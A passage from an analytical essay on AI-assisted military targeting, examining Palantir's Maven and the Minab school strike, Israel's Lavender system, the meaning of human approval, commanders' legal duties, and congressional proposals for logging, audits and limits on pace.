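The misunderstanding is also a little surprising. Several former senior officers now work for Palantir, and some of them have high-level clearances and maintain the software at CENTCOM's headquarters. Someone who wanted to know whether Maven checked the age of its intelligence could presumably have asked one of them.

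Albergotti's claim that AI might have caught the mistake is plausible, since software can be good at comparing old and new images of the same place. But his experts say reviewers had to notice an anomaly before referring a target for that analysis, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it at Minab. If the experts are right about normal practice and Bloomberg's sources are right about CENTCOM, some reviewers were waiting for software to warn them of a problem, while the software would examine a target more closely only if a reviewer asked.

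After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that before the strike Maven either lacked the kind of check some staff were counting on or did it badly, though it doesn't prove that the old software was defective.

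### Did Maven recommend the school?

On the public evidence, Maven didn't find the site. People had classified it as military years earlier, and staff entered it with that classification. Lavender, by contrast, gave Israeli officers the names of people nobody had previously suspected.

The reporting is less clear about who or what then recommended the site as a target. The Los Angeles Times reports only that it "emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets". Maven might have scored the sites and placed this one near the top, or staff might have used Maven to filter for the Guard's naval facilities and then made the recommendation themselves. The New Indian Express writes that Maven helped to prioritise targets, which is consistent with either possibility.

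Staff used Maven to prepare the list from which the recommendation came, so it did more than store the site and pass it on. But the evidence does not show that Maven independently recommended bombing this building. Even if the software produced the ranking, it would have been applying a priority that people had set. CENTCOM wanted to cripple the Guard's navy at once, and any sensible ranking would have put a supposed naval base near the top.

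The ranking could still have affected who died. The strike came in the first hours of the war, when hundreds of pupils were probably in the building and parents were hurrying there. A week later, the school might well have been empty. If software moved the strike up to the first day, it may have contributed to the deaths even if it did not make the original mistake. A log of the site's position on the list before and after Maven processed it, if one exists, would show whether this happened.

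### What Congress asked, and the report it hasn't seen

On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified the target. In a letter a few days earlier, 46 Senate Democrats had demanded an explanation. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly because it was still investigating.

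Hegseth had announced the formal inquiry that March and promised to share the truth once investigators had it. CENTCOM appointed a general from outside the command to lead it. That same month, before the inquiry could have reported, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that made Maven an official programme across the military and pushed all the services to adopt it by September.

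In July, lawmakers publicly demanded that the Pentagon release the findings from the probe of the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN reported that month that the Pentagon had delayed a related review of the intelligence (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). President Trump, who had earlier suggested that Iran was responsible, told Fox News on 14 July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. By then, according to Bloomberg's sources, some Pentagon personnel had known for more than four months that the missiles were American.

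Officials told Bloomberg in October that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, but that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon responded that the investigation was continuing, according to the Straits Times article *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers had written to Hegseth again on 8 October about civilian casualties in Iran. By 24 November, the Pentagon still hadn't released the report.

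Congress may force the Pentagon to hand over the investigation's final report, though perhaps not soon. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft has similar language. But the House bill's 30 days may not start while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation isn't finished. Even then, the House provision would send the report to a committee, not necessarily to the public.

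The delay has left even members of the relevant committees unsure of the basic facts. In November, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said there was "no reason to believe" that AI was involved in targeting in the Iran war, but that she needed to know for certain. (The quotation comes from *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI*, a report by the Iranian news agency ABNA24.) Taken literally, her first claim conflicts with Stanley's sworn declaration that AI helped to send munitions to 2,000 targets. She may have meant that nobody had shown that AI picked the targets, which fairly describes the public evidence.

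### Trusting the machine to raise an alarm

If the officials' account is right, the belief that the school was a base came from people, and nobody let Maven fire. But some of the staff at CENTCOM relied on the software to warn them if that belief was out of date, which is an unusual thing to delegate.

Psychologists would call this an error of omission, whereas the officers who accepted Lavender's names risked errors of commission. Minab is closest to grade 3 of the four grades of delegation, in which a person signs off on a machine's recommendation, but the fit is imperfect because the staff may have treated the absence of a warning as a recommendation. An army could make this mistake even with a person in charge of every choice.

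Omission is also harder to detect afterwards. A bad name that an officer accepted is on a list with its score, but a warning that never appeared leaves no log entry, so an auditor looking for overruled recommendations would find none.

The absence of a warning is evidence that a target is current only if the software would have flagged an outdated one. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets are out of date. If the software catches 80% of these, staff should see about eight warnings. If it doesn't check for them, staff see none. The chance that a working check would miss all ten is about one in ten million, if it catches or misses each one independently. So a list of 1,000 old targets without any warnings ought to have worried people, unless they had good reason to think every file was current. No public account mentions whether Maven gave warnings about other targets.

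Staff could have easily tested their assumption by making a practice list that included a few bases they knew had closed. If Maven had not flagged those bases, staff would have learned before the war that somebody had to check the dates by hand.

All of this concerns one fixed site. AI may have had a larger part in finding mobile launchers and other targets that moved, which Albergotti says is the main purpose of the military's AI. There is no comparable public account of how people checked those targets. Palantir's new tools would not remove the problem at fixed sites either. If they caught eight of every ten outdated targets, reviewers would see the warnings, conclude that the check was working and perhaps look less closely at the other two.

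## Does a human signature make it a human decision?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). If he meant only that a person approves each strike, the public evidence mostly supports him, except in air defence. People who accept this still disagree about how much of the decision that person makes.

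### The officer who answers for the strike

A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for using any AI tool lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The IDF likewise points to the authorised officer who must approve each target. This argument has some merit, because an officer who could lose his career over a bad strike has a reason to check the target before he signs, and software has no such incentive.

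Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that a shortage of analysts often meant "leaving a lot of information on the floor". If that is right, most intelligence might go unexamined without software, including reports that would show a suspect to be a civilian.

A person can be responsible for a decision without having made it. A captain who is asleep when his ship runs aground has to answer for it, though somebody else was steering. The threat of punishment makes officers careful only if they expect to be punished, and an Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on a name from Lavender, with his superiors' permission, had little reason to expect that.

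David Deptula, who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, sets a higher standard than a signature. His test is whether commanders and operators keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force". Checking that a target has a male voice would be hard to defend as a judgement that he is a militant. Deptula and the critics of military AI may therefore disagree less about the standard than about how often officers meet it.

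### When nobody is likely to refuse

The critics' basic argument is that if an officer approves every name on a list, and would have approved any other name in its place, his signature helps explain why someone dies, but the software explains why it is that particular man.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that people under pressure tend to accept what the software recommends. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, imagines a case where a partly invented intelligence assessment shapes a recommendation that someone approves within seconds. She adds that these systems can produce more data than people can process, so an officer may have plenty of evidence and still be unable to use it.

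Witnesses also warned members of Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston. None was from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was a better guide to critics' concerns than to what happens in any particular targeting cell. A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the department had put adopting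 AI ahead of governing it, and that this may have led to faulty operations (Briseño (2026), in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*).

A person can sometimes overrule a machine under great pressure. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* retells the case of Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning bunker in September 1983. The system reported five US missile launches. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles, and he broke protocol by refusing to report the alert as a confirmed attack. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the false alert.

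Petrov could check the alert against something he knew about nuclear war independently of the warning system. An officer with 40 names to approve usually has nothing similar to check against, because he can't tell a wrong name from a right one without opening the file. Petrov also said that nobody would have objected if he had passed the alert on. "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," he told the BBC. An army that wants officers to refuse bad targets has to make refusing them a normal part of the job.

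The critics' argument shows that the officer didn't choose the man, but not that the machine made every other choice. Somebody decided how long the list should be and what officers could do with it.

### The people behind the settings

Some critics of the wars think talk of machines mainly helps the people who gave the orders. The Israeli leadership let mid-ranking officers risk 20 civilian lives to kill a junior fighter, and the Trump administration chose when to attack Iran. Hegseth, who cut the teams that reviewed strikes for civilian harm, has complained of "stupid rules of engagement". Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said in Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* that focusing only on maximum lethality is "inherently incompatible with civilian protection". David Omand, the former head of GCHQ, similarly blamed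 human beings with the wrong rules in the case of Gaza.

The Foreign Service Journal (2026), a magazine for American diplomats, describes a long-standing fear that AI will serve as a "permission structure" for strikes. Commanders who already wanted to bomb more could justify it by pointing to a list of targets the system had produced, and blame the algorithm afterwards.

This view seems right about how many people die, but it doesn't explain why a particular person does. A general who sets Lavender's cut-off at 80 doesn't know that the plumber scores 82. Under Directive 3000.09, an operator can't select a whole model of tank as a target, and "everyone who scores above 80" is just as general a class, so somebody still has to pick out the individuals. If no analyst investigates them, the score determines who is targeted. People can therefore be to blame for the policy even though they left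 the choice of victims to software.

### Compared with what?

People also misidentify targets without any known help from software. On 3 May 2023 an American drone strike in north-west Syria killed Lotfi Hassan Misto, a 56-year-old whom officials first described as a senior al-Qaeda militant. Reporters found evidence that he was a farmer with no ties to terrorism. Just Security's *Death by Drones* places his death in a long history of mistakes caused by confirmation bias and outdated intelligence. The military had also counted civilians as combatants because of their sex, weapons or how close they were to fighting.

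Anyone defending software can fairly ask whether it does worse than people. Albergotti argued in Semafor that AI might have prevented the Minab strike, and B., the Israeli intelligence officer, trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier. Senator Elissa Slotkin wrote the comparison into a bill that would ban autonomous weapons that kill without appropriate human judgment. The defense secretary could waive the ban only if, among other conditions, the system's error rate was no higher than that of people doing a similar job.

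Comparing error rates is better than demanding perfection, but it ignores how many targets each method produces. Suppose people working by hand approve 50 targets a day and 10% are wrong, so they make five mistakes. If software lets them approve 500 a day and 5% are wrong, they make 25. The software would pass a test like Slotkin's and still lead to five times as many mistaken strikes. A defender could reply that the extra strikes might shorten the war, but that claim would need evidence beyond a low error rate.

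The human error rate is also unknown. After Misto's death, one official told The Washington Post that the Pentagon was "no longer confident" it had killed a senior al-Qaeda figure, while another still believed the dead man belonged to al-Qaeda. An error rate is hard to calculate when officials disagree about whether a strike was a mistake. The early Maven tests did compare software with analysts, but the task was recognising tanks, which is much easier than telling a farmer from a militant.

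Armies can use both software and human review. If software is wrong about ten names in 100 and a reviewer catches six of the ten, only four wrong names get through. Someone who favours software because it saves lives should therefore usually want the review as well. Armies could also build software to protect civilians, though a Just Security article on the Anthropic dispute says that such work remains underfunded.

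### What a commander has to know

The law requires a commander to take feasible precautions to check the target and limit civilian harm, and then to decide in good faith on the information reasonably available to him, but it doesn't require him to be right. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the 1977 treaty that sets out these precautions most fully, but both accept a duty to take those that are feasible.

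Courts should judge the decision without hindsight. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly believed that Soviet forces were close behind him. He was mistaken about that. (The tribunal convicted him of other crimes.)

An officer can sincerely trust software that he has no good reason to trust, so honest belief isn't always enough. Gary Corn, formerly a senior lawyer for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an inquiry into the Minab strike would examine whether relying on the intelligence, and on any AI output behind it, was reasonable. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. If they did, their reliance was much harder to justify.

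Lyngaas adds that the commander or his advisers have to know where the information comes from. Senior Israeli commanders received reports that didn't show which findings came from an algorithm, so unless somebody told them, they couldn't judge whether relying on the algorithm was reasonable.

A commander can probably sometimes rely lawfully on software that he knows is wrong one time in ten. Informers and analysts make mistakes too, and the law sets no maximum error rate. Much depends on what else he could have done. A Patriot crew has no time to investigate a missile that is a minute away, but an officer planning to bomb a man asleep at home often does. If half an hour with the file would expose half the mistakes, and the man sleeps there every night, an officer who skips the check has failed to take a feasible precaution, however good the software is. Nor can he defend a strike by citing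 a 10% error rate if somebody has lowered the software's cut-off since that rate was measured.

The problem gets harder across many strikes. A commander who approves 100 names from this software can honestly believe that each man is probably a fighter, while knowing that about ten of them aren't. The law mostly judges attacks one at a time, so each of the ten mistakes could look reasonable. Every army knows that some of its strikes will hit the wrong people, and that knowledge alone can't make a campaign unlawful. But the order to stop checking deserves at least as much legal attention as any single approval, because whoever gave it could have estimated how many extra mistakes would follow.

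### Who answers for the plumber?

Suppose the army kills the plumber. The analyst passed on the software's recommendation, as his orders allowed. The commander relied on the analyst, and the supplier's contract made the army responsible for the data. Each may have acted reasonably on what he knew. Just Security points out that commanders and states remain responsible when their forces use AI, but a prosecutor would still need to show what a particular person knew or ignored. Human Rights Watch wants states to acknowledge that suppliers' licenses and contracts for military AI make accountability harder.

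Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require a designated commander to be accountable for each engagement or "class of engagements". Investigators would then at least know who was accountable. But if one class covered 1,000 strikes on junior militants, the commander might be accountable for strikes on people he had never considered. Naming him could also draw attention away from a more senior officer who set the cut-off.

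### What could make approval mean more

The remedies that critics and lawmakers have discussed would do different jobs, and some would cost an army very little.

| Remedy | What it would reveal | Military cost | Has anyone adopted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of AI's role | Which strikes began with software, and what reviewers changed | Low if automatic, but the logs would be valuable to spies | Partly: one US agency labels machine-made intelligence |
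| Minimum evidence | Whether anything besides the software supported a target | Fewer targets, and some would escape | Israel reportedly did for Lavender's names, then relaxed it |
| Seeded errors | What share of wrong nominations reviewers catch | Staff time, and great care to keep planted names away from pilots | No public sign of it |
| Independent audit | Mistakes that staff missed or had reason to overlook | Outsiders would need access to secrets | No routine audit of AI-assisted strikes is publicly known |
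| Limits on pace | Little by themselves, but they would leave time for review | Low for many fixed targets, high for moving ones | No public sign of it |

Logs are probably the first requirement, because auditors can't do much without them. Schiff's bill would require detailed records of how the military selected its targets, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would also require records of targeting decisions. Just Security notes that the bills give little guidance on what such records must contain. Many people would accept a log that held only the officer's name and the time of approval, but it wouldn't help an investigator.

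The Senate's draft defence bill would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The repository's value would depend on what counts as a near miss. If staff had to report every wrong name that a reviewer caught, the military would learn a lot about how often its software makes mistakes and something about how often reviewers catch them. A case like Minab might never appear if staff reported only malfunctions, because Maven may have worked as its makers intended.

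No bill appears to require seeded errors. Schiff's comes closest, as it would require tests in realistic settings that include civilians, and assessments of how people and machines work together. A separate bill by Kelly and the Republican senator Tom Cotton would make the department study whether using AI weakens its operators' skills. The tests or the study could reveal that reviewers miss mistakes, but testing before deployment can't measure how carefully they check after months at war.

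Limits on pace have the least support. Just Security found none in the bills and says the American military tends to resist them. Deptula's doubts about civilian-harm procedures suggest why. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would probably be of little use against an opponent like China, because the pace and scale would be very different. A missile launcher may also move or fire before a long review ends.

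The burden of checking looks much smaller for fixed targets. Airwars counted 17,000 targets that the United States and Israel struck in Iran over 40 days, or 425 a day. Spending half an hour checking each one would take about 27 people working eight-hour shifts. An army could therefore tie the number of fixed targets it approves to the number of trained reviewers it has, and exempt anything about to fire from that limit.

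Congress has so far concentrated on who must be in control. Under the Senate draft, commanders must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026)). The draft defines this as being able to supervise, intervene in or stop the use of force, comply with the law and understand the weapon's operational context. An officer who never opened a file could still have had all of these abilities. The draft would also ban lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Slotkin's bill used similar words without defining them, which a critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft called a loophole.

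The House version goes further on software that only recommends. It would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to target selection and mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called that a "big change" (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). The revised directive would also have to cover traceability and audits. The House passed its bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, when the Senate had not yet begun debate (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text (Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026).

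None of the bills appears to set a minimum standard of evidence for choosing a target. Israel reportedly relaxed its own standard for Lavender's names when the war in Gaza began, so an army can weaken an internal rule just when it is nominating the most people as targets. A statute would be harder to drop, but commanders would probably ask for a waiver because it would also bind them in emergencies its drafters hadn't foreseen.
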